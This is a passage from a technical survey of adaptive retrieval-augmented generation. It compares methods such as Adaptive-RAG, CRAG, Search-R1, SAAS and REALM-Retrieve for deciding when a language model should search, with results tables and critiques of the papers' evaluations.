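A helper that reads only text also works with closed models, and it doesn't rely on the main model's confidence. FLARE and DRAGIN don't search when a model is confident and wrong. A helper trained on the model's past mistakes might learn, for example, that the model often fails on questions about minor composers, and send those questions to the retriever. But the helper's only information about the main model comes from its training labels.

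### Adaptive-RAG sorts the questions

Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive-RAG*, trained a classifier to read each question and choose one of three strategies:

- **A:** The main model answers without retrieval.
- **B:** The system retrieves once, as in plain retrieval.
- **C:** The model alternates between reasoning and searching until it reaches an answer.

The classifier is a fine-tuned T5-Large, an older language model with 770 million parameters. No existing dataset recorded how much retrieval each question needs, so the researchers made their own labels. They tried all three strategies on 400 questions from each of six datasets. Each question got the label of the simplest strategy that answered it correctly. If all three failed, the question was labelled B if it came from a single-hop dataset and C if it came from a multi-hop one. They also added questions labelled only by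 the dataset they came from.

In one example, the question was which famous corporate logo changed to a flat, sans-serif design in its first major change since 1999. The classifier chose A, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered Google. Under the popularity rule of Mallen and colleagues, the system retrieved passages that were partly about Microsoft, and the model answered Microsoft.

The table gives average accuracy on 500 test questions from each dataset, counting an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. The average number of retrieval steps is in parentheses. FLAN-T5 is a family of small open models. The last row shows what a perfect classifier would achieve.

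| | FLAN-T5 3B | FLAN-T5 11B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 16.0 (0) | 19.3 (0) | 44.3 (0) |
| Plain retrieval | 38.9 (1) | 41.9 (1) | 45.3 (1) |
| Popularity rule | 26.7 (0.5) | 29.7 (0.5) | 45.3 (0.5) |
| Adaptive-RAG | 42.1 (2.2) | 43.8 (1.4) | 49.0 (1.0) |
| Strategy C for every question | 43.7 (4.7) | 45.2 (2.1) | 49.7 (2.8) |
| Perfect classifier | 49.9 (1.3) | 52.2 (0.8) | 58.6 (0.5) |

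Adaptive-RAG beat plain retrieval by 1.9 to 3.7 points. It came within 1.6 points of using strategy C for every question, with 37–63% fewer retrieval steps. This saves considerable time, since the three strategies took 0.35, 3.08 and 27.18 seconds per question.

Adaptive-RAG's gain over plain retrieval came from searching more on hard questions, not from skipping retrieval on easy ones. With the 3B model, it beat plain retrieval on three multi-hop datasets, by 10.8 points on MuSiQue, 8.0 on HotpotQA and 3.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA. It never beat plain retrieval on the single-hop datasets, where it tied on Natural Questions and scored 1 point lower on SQuAD and 2 lower on TriviaQA. With the 11B model, it scored 4.6 points lower on TriviaQA.

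The classifier's errors help explain this. It chose the right label 54.5% of the time overall, but only 30.5% for questions that the model could answer without retrieval. It sent 47% of those questions to a single search and 22% to several. A smaller classifier with 60 million parameters did nearly as well overall (53.5%), so size was probably not the obstacle. The wording of a question may contain little evidence of whether a particular model has memorized the answer.

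A perfect classifier would have raised accuracy by another 8 to 10 points while searching less. This estimate is somewhat too optimistic, because it counts every strategy that succeeded, even by a lucky guess.

### Corrective RAG checks the passages

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, instead ran the separate model after the search. Their method, CRAG, uses another fine-tuned T5-Large as an evaluator to score each passage from −1 (irrelevant) to 1 (relevant). They trained it on PopQA questions outside the test set, using passages from the Wikipedia page of the question's subject as relevant examples and other passages from the search results as irrelevant ones.

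The retriever generally returns ten passages, and two thresholds turn their scores into a verdict:

| Verdict | Condition | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | At least one passage scores above the upper threshold | Refines the passages |
| Incorrect | Every passage scores below the lower threshold | Discards the passages and searches the web |
| Ambiguous | Any other case | Combines the refined passages with web results |

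Yan and colleagues chose the thresholds by experiment. The upper and lower values were 0.59 and −0.99 for PopQA, 0.5 and −0.91 for PubHealth and ARC-Challenge, and 0.95 and −0.91 for biographies. On PopQA, the system therefore discards the ten passages only if the evaluator rates every one as almost certainly irrelevant.

To refine passages, the software splits them into strips of a few sentences and scores each strip with the same evaluator. It drops strips that score below −0.5 and joins up to five of the highest-scoring ones. For a web search, ChatGPT reduces the question to a few keywords. The software then searches Google, prioritizing Wikipedia pages, and the evaluator selects the relevant paragraphs.

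Take the PopQA question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" He was a politician. The search results and scores below are invented:

- **Correct.** The retriever finds Feilden's biography, which scores 0.85. The software keeps the strip that describes his time in Parliament and drops one about the history of his constituency. The model answers from what remains.
- **Incorrect.** All ten passages are about unrelated people and score below −0.99. The software discards them and searches the web for "Henry Feilden, occupation". The model answers from the selected web paragraphs.
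- **Ambiguous.** The best passage is about Feilden's family and mentions him once. It scores −0.2, between the thresholds. The model receives the strips that survive refinement together with paragraphs from the web.

### How much the verdicts help

Yan and colleagues tested CRAG with the ordinary Llama 2 7B and with the version that Asai and colleagues fine-tuned for Self-RAG. They also fed CRAG's corrected passages into the full Self-RAG method.

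| | PopQA | Biographies | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, plain retrieval | 50.5 | 44.9 | 48.9 | 43.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, CRAG | 54.9 | 47.7 | 59.5 | 53.7 |
| Self-RAG's model, plain retrieval | 52.8 | 59.2 | 39.0 | 53.2 |
| Self-RAG's model, CRAG | 59.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| Self-RAG | 54.9 | 81.2 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| Self-RAG with corrected passages | 61.8 | 86.2 | 74.8 | 67.2 |

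CRAG beat plain retrieval in every comparison, but its largest gain, on PubHealth, is suspicious because plain retrieval scored only 39.0% on true-or-false claims, which is worse than guessing. Yan and colleagues found that the ordinary Llama 2 often failed to answer "true" or "false", so some of the gain may come from putting answers in the right format. The gains of 4.4 and 7.0 points on PopQA are easier to interpret, though the evaluator was also trained on PopQA.

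The ablations on PopQA separate the verdicts from the other parts of the method:

| | Llama 2 7B | Self-RAG's model |
|---|---|---|
| Full CRAG | 54.9 | 59.8 |
| No "correct" verdict | 53.2 | 58.3 |
| No "incorrect" verdict | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| No "ambiguous" verdict | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Always combine both sources | 52.7 | 58.0 |
| Always use only the web | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| No refinement of passages | 49.8 | 54.2 |
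| Plain retrieval plus web results | 52.2 | 53.8 |

Yan and colleagues credit the difference between CRAG and the last row to self-correction, but that baseline also lacks refinement. A fairer test of the verdicts is to compare CRAG with the system that always combines both sources, which it beat by about 2 points. Removing refinement lowered CRAG's score by more than 5 points, and with Llama 2 it left CRAG slightly below plain retrieval. The small evaluator model also does the refining, so it was useful, but more for trimming passages than for choosing where to look.

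Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, reran the method with the original evaluator and Phi-3-mini, a newer model with 3.8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 51.4% with plain retrieval to 54.4% on PopQA, and from 84.8% to 85.2% on ARC-Challenge. The evaluator's verdicts were informative on PopQA, where Phi-3-mini answered 78.1% of questions correctly after a "correct" verdict, 36.1% after "incorrect" and 19.3% after "ambiguous".

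The evaluator seems to work largely by matching names. Yalavarthi measured how much each word contributed to the evaluator's score in nine examples. "Henry" raised the score when the question about Henry Feilden was paired with his biography and lowered it when the passage was about mitochondria. For "Who directed Titanic?", a passage with the right answer still scored poorly, perhaps because film titles were rare in the training data. Nine examples are too few to be conclusive, but the results on ARC-Challenge are consistent with this explanation. Its science questions seldom name anyone, and the evaluator classified 88.3% of them as ambiguous.

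A passage can also match the name but lack the answer. Phi-3-mini got only 5% of PopQA's questions about people's religion right, although the evaluator's most common verdict on these questions was "correct". An evaluator that matches names would probably also give a high score to the passage about Abraham Lincoln's son.

Passages that are relevant but misleading cause more problems. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) tested how well models check factual claims when given such passages. Llama 2 scored 50.57% without retrieval and 37.24% with CRAG. CRAG's evaluator learned to recognize relevance, so it can accept a relevant passage that is wrong, and the web search can bring in more misleading text.

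### Deciding from features of the question

Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, tried to decide whether to search without calling the main model at all. They computed 27 features in seven groups and trained simple classifiers on them:

- **Graph:** how many facts Wikidata holds about the people and things named in the question.
- **Popularity:** how often people view their Wikipedia pages.
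- **Frequency:** how often their names appear in a large text collection.
- **Question type:** the probability that the question asks for a count, a comparison, a superlative and so on, according to a small language model.
- **Complexity:** whether the question needs more than one step, according to another small model.
- **Knowledgability:** the main model's rating of its own knowledge of each name, collected in advance.
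- **Context relevance:** how relevant the retrieved passages appear.

The last two groups fit the idea only loosely. Knowledgability still relies on the main model's self-assessment, and context relevance is available only after a search, so it cannot be used to avoid that search.

The researchers tested the features with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table gives accuracy by containment, with the average number of searches per question in parentheses. "Ideal" means always deciding correctly whether to search.

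| | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 (0) | 17.6 (0) | 63.6 (0) | 31.8 (0) | 28.6 (0) | 10.6 (0) |
| Always search | 49.6 (1) | 31.2 (1) | 61.0 (1) | 37.4 (1) | 41.0 (1) | 10.0 (1) |
| Popularity | 49.8 (0.92) | 31.2 (1.00) | 63.2 (0.15) | 35.6 (0.84) | 41.0 (0.94) | 10.0 (0.96) |
| Question type | 49.6 (0.88) | 30.4 (0.97) | 64.0 (0.29) | 35.6 (0.74) | 39.6 (0.88) | 10.0 (1.00) |
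| Ideal | 60.8 (0.55) | 36.0 (0.82) | 73.6 (0.36) | 50.0 (0.68) | 46.0 (0.71) | 16.4 (0.89) |

Leaving the decision to a separate model mainly reduces computation. On Natural Questions, a system using popularity needed about 18 trillion operations per question, nearly all of them to write the answer. A trigger based on token entropy needed 27 trillion, DRAGIN 261 trillion and Rowen 1,865 trillion. With an uncertainty trigger, the main model must start answering before the system can decide whether to retrieve, while popularity figures can be stored in a database beforehand.

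However, the features did not save many searches. On Natural Questions, the entropy trigger searched on 58% of questions and scored 50.6%, while the popularity trigger searched on 92% and scored 49.8%. The features cut searching sharply only on TriviaQA, where the model did better without retrieval anyway.

Marina and colleagues conclude that their features match uncertainty methods. The scores are roughly equal, but they are weak evidence of how well the features distinguish between individual questions. No single group of features beat the better of "never search" and "always search" by more than a point on any dataset. The classifiers seem mostly to have learned which of those two policies suits each dataset, which a developer could find out by trying both on a few hundred questions.

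Sorting questions by type is much easier. Bansal and Agarwal (2026), in *Lightweight Query Routing for Adaptive RAG*, trained simple classifiers to label 7,727 questions as factual, reasoning or summarization. The best one used only weighted counts of words and word pairs, and was right 93.2% of the time. Assigning a fixed retrieval strategy to each type would use 28.1% fewer tokens than using the most token-intensive strategy for every question. Bansal and Agarwal calculated that saving without generating any answers, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. Words such as "summarize" and "compare" indicate a question's type, but not whether a model already knows the answer. This probably explains much of the gap between this classifier's 93.2% and Adaptive-RAG's 54.5%.

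### When the model or the index changes

Adaptive-RAG's labels record how one model performed with one retriever and one collection of text, so they can quickly go out of date when the model is replaced. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, FLAN-T5 3B answered 16.0% of the questions correctly without retrieval, and GPT-3.5 answered 44.3%. Questions a model can answer alone should get label A, so switching from FLAN-T5 to GPT-3.5 would change the correct label for at least 28% of questions. A classifier trained for FLAN-T5 would still send many of these to the retriever, which wastes searches and can make answers worse.

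The labels also depend on the index. A question that needs one search of Wikipedia may need several in a company's files, or may have no answer there. To update the labels, developers have to run every strategy on the training questions again. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) similarly argues that Adaptive-RAG's classifications may not match what a given model can do or carry over to other systems.

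The most direct test of such changes concerns a related decision, which of five retrievers to use for each question. In *RAGCompass*, Six, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read the passages from all five and pick the set that would lead to the best answer. They compared it with three routers that choose without reading the passages. Their main results cover only the 18.7% of test questions on which the choice of retriever made a clear difference. On those questions, the best single retriever had an F1 of 27.8%, the passage-reading router 35.5% and the best of the other routers 28.0%. Over all questions, the passage-reading router's advantage over the best single retriever fell from 7.7 points to 2.3.

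Six and colleagues then changed one component at a time:

- **New questions and collection.** They left each dataset out of training in turn. The passage-reading router kept all of its gain on HotpotQA, 84% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 49% on MuSiQue. On Natural Questions it had almost no gain to lose.
- **New retriever.** Leaving one retriever out of training lowered F1 by 0.2 to 1.2 points.
- **New answering model.** When Qwen2.5 7B replaced Llama 3.1 8B, the router kept 71% of its advantage.

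The routers that did not read passages never beat the best single retriever on a new dataset or with a new retriever. But they had barely beaten it on familiar data, so their failure is better evidence of weak signals than of poor transfer. Six and colleagues also wrote their own versions of these routers, which may differ from the originals.

One of the three, *R³AG* (2026), did better in its designers' own tests. They trained it with Llama 3 8B, and it remained competitive without retraining when Qwen3-8B wrote the answers. In Six and colleagues' version, it sent nearly every question to the same retriever. Both experiments used answering models of seven or eight billion parameters, so they do not show how well a router would transfer to one of today's leading models.

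Routing was more robust when it used the retrieved passages, but that requires searching first. Six and colleagues' system has to run all five retrievers before it can choose. A helper model meant to skip needless searches must decide from the question alone, where the evidence is weakest.

In 2024, Google offered developers a commercial version of this approach, an option for its Gemini models that scored each prompt from 0 to 1 for how likely a search was to help. The system searched if the score reached a threshold, 0.3 by default. In an example from Google's documentation, "Who won the latest F1 grand prix?" scored 0.97. Agno, which makes software for building AI agents, now describes the option as a legacy tool and recommends a different search setting for Gemini 2.0 and later models.

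## Training reasoning models to search as they think

The newest approach gives the decision about when to search back to the main model and trains that model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, searching whenever it chooses, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Supporters think knowing when to search is a skill that a model learns best from whether its final answer was right.

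Rewarding a model for its final answer requires no labels for individual searches. Such labels may not reflect what the model knows, or may go out of date as it changes. The reward also trains the model to decide when to search, choose what to search for and read the results well, because the answer depends on all three. The need for a search may become clear only partway through the reasoning. For example, a model asked for the city where Abraham Lincoln's wife was born may remember that he married Mary Todd and need to look up only her birthplace.

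Prompting a small model to search as it reasons, without training it to do so, can work worse than plain retrieval. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 7B on seven datasets. It averaged 30.4% exact match with plain retrieval, but only 23.9% with IRCoT and 20.6% with Search-o1, which rely on prompting alone.

### Search-R1, step by step

Search-R1 trains a model on questions with known answers. Each attempt goes as follows:

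1. The prompt tells the model to reason before it acts, and to search if it lacks some knowledge. It adds that the model "can search as many times as you want".
2. To search, the model writes a query between two markers. The software stops the model there and sends the query to the retriever.
3. The software inserts the top three passages into the text, between another pair of markers, and the model continues from there.
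4. The model reasons about the new passages, then searches again or gives its answer. If it does neither, the software inserts a sentence telling it to rethink.
5. The attempt ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 if it does not.

Training then adjusts the model to maximize

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

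The second term discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point, and β sets how strongly. The researchers tried two standard algorithms. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward from the text so far, and makes tokens more likely if they led to a better result than predicted. GRPO needs no second network because it compares several attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If three of four attempts are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The update then makes every token the model wrote in the right attempts more likely, including its search queries, and every token it wrote in the wrong attempt less likely.

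The update masks the tokens of the retrieved passages, as Self-RAG's training did. Without masking, the average score of the 7B model fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

*ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, describes a similar method that uses GRPO. Neither method needs worked examples of good searching.

### Search-R1's results

Jin and colleagues trained their models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The table gives exact match scores for Qwen2.5 7B. The "instruct" model was already trained to follow instructions, and the "base" model was not. Bamboogle is a small set of two-hop questions written by hand.

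| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki-MultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, instruct | 13.4 | 40.8 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
| Plain retrieval, instruct | 34.9 | 58.5 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| Trained to reason without search, instruct | 27.0 | 53.7 | 19.9 | 23.7 | 29.2 | 7.2 | 29.3 | 27.1 |
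| Search-R1, instruct | 39.3 | 61.0 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 36.8 | 38.5 |
| Search-R1, base | 48.0 | 63.8 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 | 43.1 |

The better Search-R1 model beat plain retrieval by 12.7 points on average, and by more than 13 points on each of the four multi-hop datasets. With Qwen2.5 3B, the average rose less, from 27.0% to 32.5%.

Some of the gain probably comes from reinforcement learning itself rather than from searching. Reinforcement learning raised the instruct model's average by 9 points even without a search engine, perhaps partly by teaching it to give short answers that match the reference. The plain-retrieval model had no such training. The comparison would be fairer if it also included a model trained by the same method to answer from a single search.

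The results also depend on the training algorithm. The 7B base model averaged 43.1% with PPO and 35.0% with GRPO, while the other three models scored about a point higher with GRPO. Jin and colleagues consider the two algorithms comparable. GRPO learned faster but became unstable after many steps.

### Why rewarding only correct answers leads to needless searches

Search-R1 gives a right answer the same reward whether the model searched five times or not at all. Searching often turns a wrong answer into a right one and carries no penalty, so the safest policy is to search every time. Jin and colleagues observed that their model searched more as training went on.

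In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way and tracked when it searched. By step 50, it almost always searched before answering. Later in training, about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. The reward also discourages abstention. *BAPO* (2026) found that a search model declined to answer far less often after such training.

Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each search discourages useful searches as much as needless ones. When Tang and colleagues tried this, the number of searches fell sharply, accuracy dropped below that of a model trained without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. The right number of searches also changes as the model learns, since the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

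### Three ways to put a price on searching

IKEA, a method from May 2025, rewards a correct answer more if it took fewer searches. *R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a bonus to the correct attempt with the fewest searches. SAAS penalizes searches only if the model has shown that it didn't need them. The table applies each reward to four invented attempts at "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", assuming the model usually answers this question correctly with search switched off.

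| Attempt | Search-R1 | IKEA | R1-Searcher++ | SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no search | 1 | 1.60 | 1 + bonus | 1 |
| Right, one search | 1 | 1.40 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Right, three searches | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Wrong, one search | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

IKEA's reward for a right answer after n searches is

1 + 0.6 × (1 − n/3)

where 3 is the maximum number of searches. A wrong answer earns 0.05 if the model searched and nothing if it didn't, so a model that keeps failing on a question still has a small reason to look it up. Output in the wrong format earns −1. The training questions matter too. IKEA's designers sampled several answers to each question without retrieval, labelled it easy if any was right, and trained on equal numbers of easy and hard questions. With only easy questions, the model would learn never to search, and with only hard ones, always to search.

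R1-Searcher++ marks each reasoning step as using either internal or external knowledge. An answer earns 1 if it contains the reference and is no longer than ten words, a limit that Song and colleagues added because the model had learned to write long answers to improve its chances. The bonus for the right attempt with the fewest searches is

2 × (variance in the number of searches across attempts)

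up to a cap. The idea is that a large variance shows that many of the searches were optional. But if every attempt searches twice, the variance is zero and so is the bonus, even if the model could have answered from memory.

The model is also trained to memorize what it finds. When it answers correctly after a search, a second model rewrites the reasoning as if the facts had been recalled from memory, and the main model trains on the rewrite. This could make later searches for the same facts unnecessary, although memorized facts can go out of date.

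SAAS tests directly whether a question needs a search. For each training question, the current model makes four attempts with search switched off and four with it on, and the results determine the price:

- **No search needed.** At least two of the attempts without search were right. Every search in a right answer costs 0.05.
- **Search needed.** No attempt without search was right, but at least one with search was. The cost applies only to searches beyond the smallest number that produced a right answer.
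- **Unclear.** In all other cases, searches are free.

The model therefore repeats the test as it learns, and a question's category can change. Tang and colleagues also leave the penalty for searching out of the first stage of training and add it once accuracy stops improving, so that the model learns to use search before it learns to limit its searches.

A search penalty of 0.05 can strongly affect training even when a right answer earns a reward of 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. If all the attempts in a group are right, their rewards differ only in the search penalty, and the division makes these differences count about as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. This may be why a badly aimed penalty does so much damage.

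### Fewer searches, but not always better decisions

The table compares each method with one that does not penalize searches. IKEA is scored by exact match and the other methods by the share of answers a judging model accepted, so accuracy is comparable only within a row.

| Method | Model | Compared with | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Searches before | Searches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
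| IKEA | Qwen2.5 3B | Search-R1 | 45.9 | 48.4 | 1.64 | 1.07 |
| IKEA | Qwen2.5 7B | Search-R1 | 45.0 | 50.1 | 1.85 | 0.91 |
| R1-Searcher++ | Qwen2.5 7B | R1-Searcher | 52.9 | 55.2 | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| SAAS | Qwen2.5 3B | GRPO, reward for answers only | 46.5 | 45.8 | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| SAAS | Qwen2.5 7B | GRPO, reward for answers only | 50.2 | 48.7 | 2.94 | 0.97 |

All three methods save many searches. However, IKEA's gain in accuracy over Search-R1 does not seem to come from the part of its reward that depends on searches. With only that part removed, the 3B model scored 48.6% with 1.86 searches, compared with 48.4% and 1.07 for the full method. Including it cut searches by 42% and left accuracy almost unchanged. The gain must have come from something else, such as the prompt or the balanced training questions.

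Removing only the 0.05 reward for a failed search reportedly lowered average accuracy to 43.2%. That average includes a score of 0.21% on hard questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, where the other versions scored 21–25%. The 0.21 looks like a fraction that should have been entered as 21%. If so, the average is about 45.8%, and the reward improves accuracy by about half as much as reported.

The 3B model also didn't learn to recognize which questions it could answer without searching. It averaged 1.00 searches on easy questions from Natural Questions and 1.02 on hard ones, so it seems to have learned to search once regardless of the question. The 7B instruct model did better, averaging 0.59 searches on easy questions and 0.89 on hard ones.

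R1-Searcher++ raised judged accuracy but not F1, which averages 53.7% across the four datasets, compared with 54.5% for R1-Searcher. (The paper reports averages of 45.3% and 45.6%, which do not match its own scores for each dataset.) The bonus accounts for only part of the reduction in searches. Without it, the model made 1.91 searches per question instead of 1.74 on Bamboogle, and 2.37 instead of 2.06 on MuSiQue.

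Song and colleagues give an example of the behavior they wanted. When asked who was president in the year Citibank was founded, their model searched for the year, 1812, and then recalled James Madison without another search. Search-R1 also answered correctly but made more queries.

SAAS has the fairest comparison, because its baseline differs mainly in the reward. With the 7B model, it made 67% fewer searches than the baseline and lost 1.5 points of accuracy. Tang and colleagues' claim that SAAS reduces searches without compromising accuracy is true of single-hop questions, where no score fell by more than 0.6 points. On the multi-hop datasets HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, the 7B model lost 2.7 to 4.0 points, so some of the searches it skipped there were useful.

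The ablations support repeating the test during training. The 3B model's score fell from 45.8% to 42.8% when the categories were fixed in advance using the untrained model, and to 40.9% when the penalty applied from the start.

Reductions in searches relative to Search-R1 are hard to compare between papers because the baseline's own search count varies. On 2WikiMultihopQA with a 7B model, Search-R1 averaged 1.43 searches in Tang and colleagues' tests and 3.71 in Song and colleagues'. A method can appear to save many searches partly because the version of Search-R1 it was compared with searched more than necessary.

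Other methods use different training signals. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes FrugalRAG, which learns an explicit stop action, and SSRL, in which a model practices by searching its own memory and gets a real search engine only after training. ReZero, described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), encourages more searching by rewarding the model for trying again after a search.

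The resources a search uses also don't indicate whether its results will be good. *KbSD* (2026) describes a framework with four cases instead of two, depending on whether the model's memory is reliable and whether the retrieved evidence is. The model should combine the two sources if both are reliable, use the reliable one if only one is, and refuse to answer if neither is.

### REALM-Retrieve leaves the reasoning model unchanged

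Reinforcement learning on a large model is expensive, and only someone who can change the model's weights can do it. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, instead train small networks around a fixed reasoning model. Their method, REALM-Retrieve, extends the uncertainty triggers of FLARE and DRAGIN from tokens and sentences to whole steps of reasoning:

1. A small classifier divides the reasoning into steps, each a complete inference. A step averages 127 tokens and a sentence 23.
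2. After each step, the software computes an uncertainty score.
3. A small network, the policy, reads the question, the reasoning so far, the score and the record of earlier searches, and decides whether to search. Another network produces the query.
4. If the policy chooses to search, the software pauses the model and inserts the most relevant sentences from the results. The model then continues reasoning.

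The score is

0.40 × U₁ + 0.35 × U₂ + 0.25 × U₃

- **U₁, stated uncertainty.** The software asks the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that its current conclusion is correct.
- **U₂, uncertain coverage.** The software searches the collection for each person or thing that the step names, and computes the entropy of the search scores. This is high when the collection has little on a name or the results are ambiguous.
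- **U₃, disagreement.** At important steps, the model writes three alternative continuations, and the software measures how much they differ.

None of these needs token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces don't provide. For models that cannot stop to rate their own confidence, a small network estimates U₁ from the text, but less accurately (an AUROC of 0.71 versus 0.83).

The policy learns by reinforcement from the reward

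F1 − λ₁ × (number of searches) − λ₂ × (search delay)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the price of each. This is a fixed price per search, the kind that failed for Tang and colleagues. The reasoning model's weights don't change here, so the price cannot damage its reasoning, and Guo and colleagues start with a high price and lower it during training.

In one example, the question is who directed the film that won Best Picture in the year the Berlin Wall fell. The model recalled the year, 1989, with little uncertainty and did not search. It then named *Driving Miss Daisy* with a U₁ of 0.68 and a U₂ of 0.81, which contribute 0.56 to the score before any disagreement is counted. The policy searched to check the film and later searched again to find the director.

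The table gives results on MuSiQue with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek.

| | F1 | Searches | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 48.7 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Plain retrieval | 59.4 | 1.0 | 13.2 |
| FLARE | 62.3 | 2.8 | 16.9 |
| IRCoT | 65.4 | 3.4 | 18.7 |
| Search-R1 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 15.8 |
| REALM-Retrieve | 71.2 | 1.8 | 14.1 |

REALM-Retrieve scored 5.8 points higher than IRCoT with 47% fewer searches. With DeepSeek's full 671-billion-parameter model, it reached 77.8% with 1.9 searches, while IRCoT reached 71.8% with 3.6.

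The IRCoT baseline cannot have searched after every sentence, as Guo and colleagues say it did, because it averaged only 3.4 searches per question while using more than 11,000 tokens, which is hundreds of sentences. It must have had a search limit or searched during a much shorter text. The comparison with plain retrieval is easier to interpret. The gain there was 11.8 points with 0.8 extra searches.

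The best evidence for the trigger comes from replacing the uncertainty score with random values, which lowered F1 to 62.7% while the number of searches stayed at 1.8. Removing the learned queries lowered F1 by only 1.8 points. In DRAGIN's tests, by contrast, the trigger improved on plain retrieval only when combined with a better query. Timing may matter more in long reasoning, where a badly timed passage can mislead the model. Of REALM-Retrieve's failures, 31% involved passages that arrived while the model was still exploring approaches to the problem, and 18% involved passages that contradicted sound reasoning.

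The policy also transfers fairly well. After training on HotpotQA, it scored 68.9% on MuSiQue, 2.3 points below a policy trained on MuSiQue itself.

### How commercial assistants decide to search

Today's commercial models mostly decide for themselves whether to search. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, once a developer enables web search, the model can choose whether to use it based on the prompt. OpenAI's guide to tools says a model will typically search if the prompt asks for information from after the model's training cutoff. Developers can override the model's choice with a setting.

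The amount of searching depends on the kind of model. In what OpenAI calls non-reasoning search, the model passes the user's query to the search tool and answers from the top results, without planning. This is close to plain retrieval and suits quick lookups. In agentic search, a reasoning model manages the search as it works. Microsoft offers both modes for the OpenAI models it hosts, and developers choose between them based on the depth and speed they need. Adaptive-RAG's classifier made a similar choice automatically for each question.

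Google has moved in the same direction. In 2024 it offered an adjustable threshold for Gemini, which its announcement said was meant to avoid the cost and delay of unnecessary searches. Developers had to turn the threshold on, because Google's default was to search for every prompt. Only Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 supported it, according to Google Cloud's documentation. Google now provides its search engine as a tool that the model can use when it generates a response.

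These guides explain how to use the models, not how the companies trained them, so they are not evidence that commercial models learned from rewards like Search-R1's or SAAS's. They do show that current models still use Self-RAG's basic mechanism, in which the model writes a search request and the software carries it out. Search-R1 has none of Self-RAG's special tokens for grading each passage and sentence, so the model is left to judge passages in its ordinary reasoning. Its prompt requires the model to reason after every search, and the model can use that reasoning to assess the passages, as Chain-of-Note does with reading notes, but it doesn't have to comment on each one.

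Developers have also lost some control over how often models search. Users of Self-RAG and developers using the early Gemini models could adjust the threshold for searching. When search is a tool, developers can require it or leave it out, but otherwise the main way to change how often a model searches is to ask in the prompt.

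## Can a model tell when it needs to look something up?

Self-RAG, DRAGIN, Adaptive-RAG and SAAS work differently, but all rely on some signal to identify the questions on which a search will help. If the signal is useless, the system skips searches at random, and its accuracy is between the accuracy of never searching and always searching. Developers would then do better to pick one of those two policies.

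### Thirty-five methods on the same questions

*Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of these signals. It tested 35 adaptive methods with one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and one retriever, BM25 over Wikipedia. The test used 500 questions from each of six datasets, three single-hop and three multi-hop, and scored each answer by whether it contained the reference answer.

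Eight of the methods were published retrieval systems, including DRAGIN, FLARE, SeaKR, Adaptive-RAG and three versions of Rowen. The other 27 were general measures of uncertainty, which the researchers turned into triggers for retrieval. The model answers without retrieval, and the software computes an uncertainty score. A small classifier, trained on other questions from the same dataset, then decides whether to keep the answer or to retrieve once and answer again. One of the simplest measures is mean entropy, the average entropy of the answer's tokens. Another, lexical similarity, compares the wording of several sampled answers.

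The study also includes an ideal chooser, which searches exactly when the model's unaided answer is wrong, so it is right whenever the model is right either alone or with passages. It beats never searching by the share of answers that retrieval corrects, and it beats always searching by the share that retrieval changes from right to wrong. On TriviaQA, the model scored 63.6% with no searches, 61.0% with a search every time and 73.6% with the ideal chooser, so retrieval corrected 10.0% of the answers and changed 12.6% from right to wrong.

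The table shows the same subtraction for all six datasets. The "better fixed policy" is never searching or always searching, whichever scored higher. The last column shows how far the best uncertainty measure closed the gap between that policy and the ideal chooser.

| | Repaired, % | Damaged, % | Better fixed policy | Best uncertainty measure | Ideal chooser | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
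| Natural Questions | 16.2 | 11.2 | 49.6 (always) | 51.2 | 60.8 | 14% |
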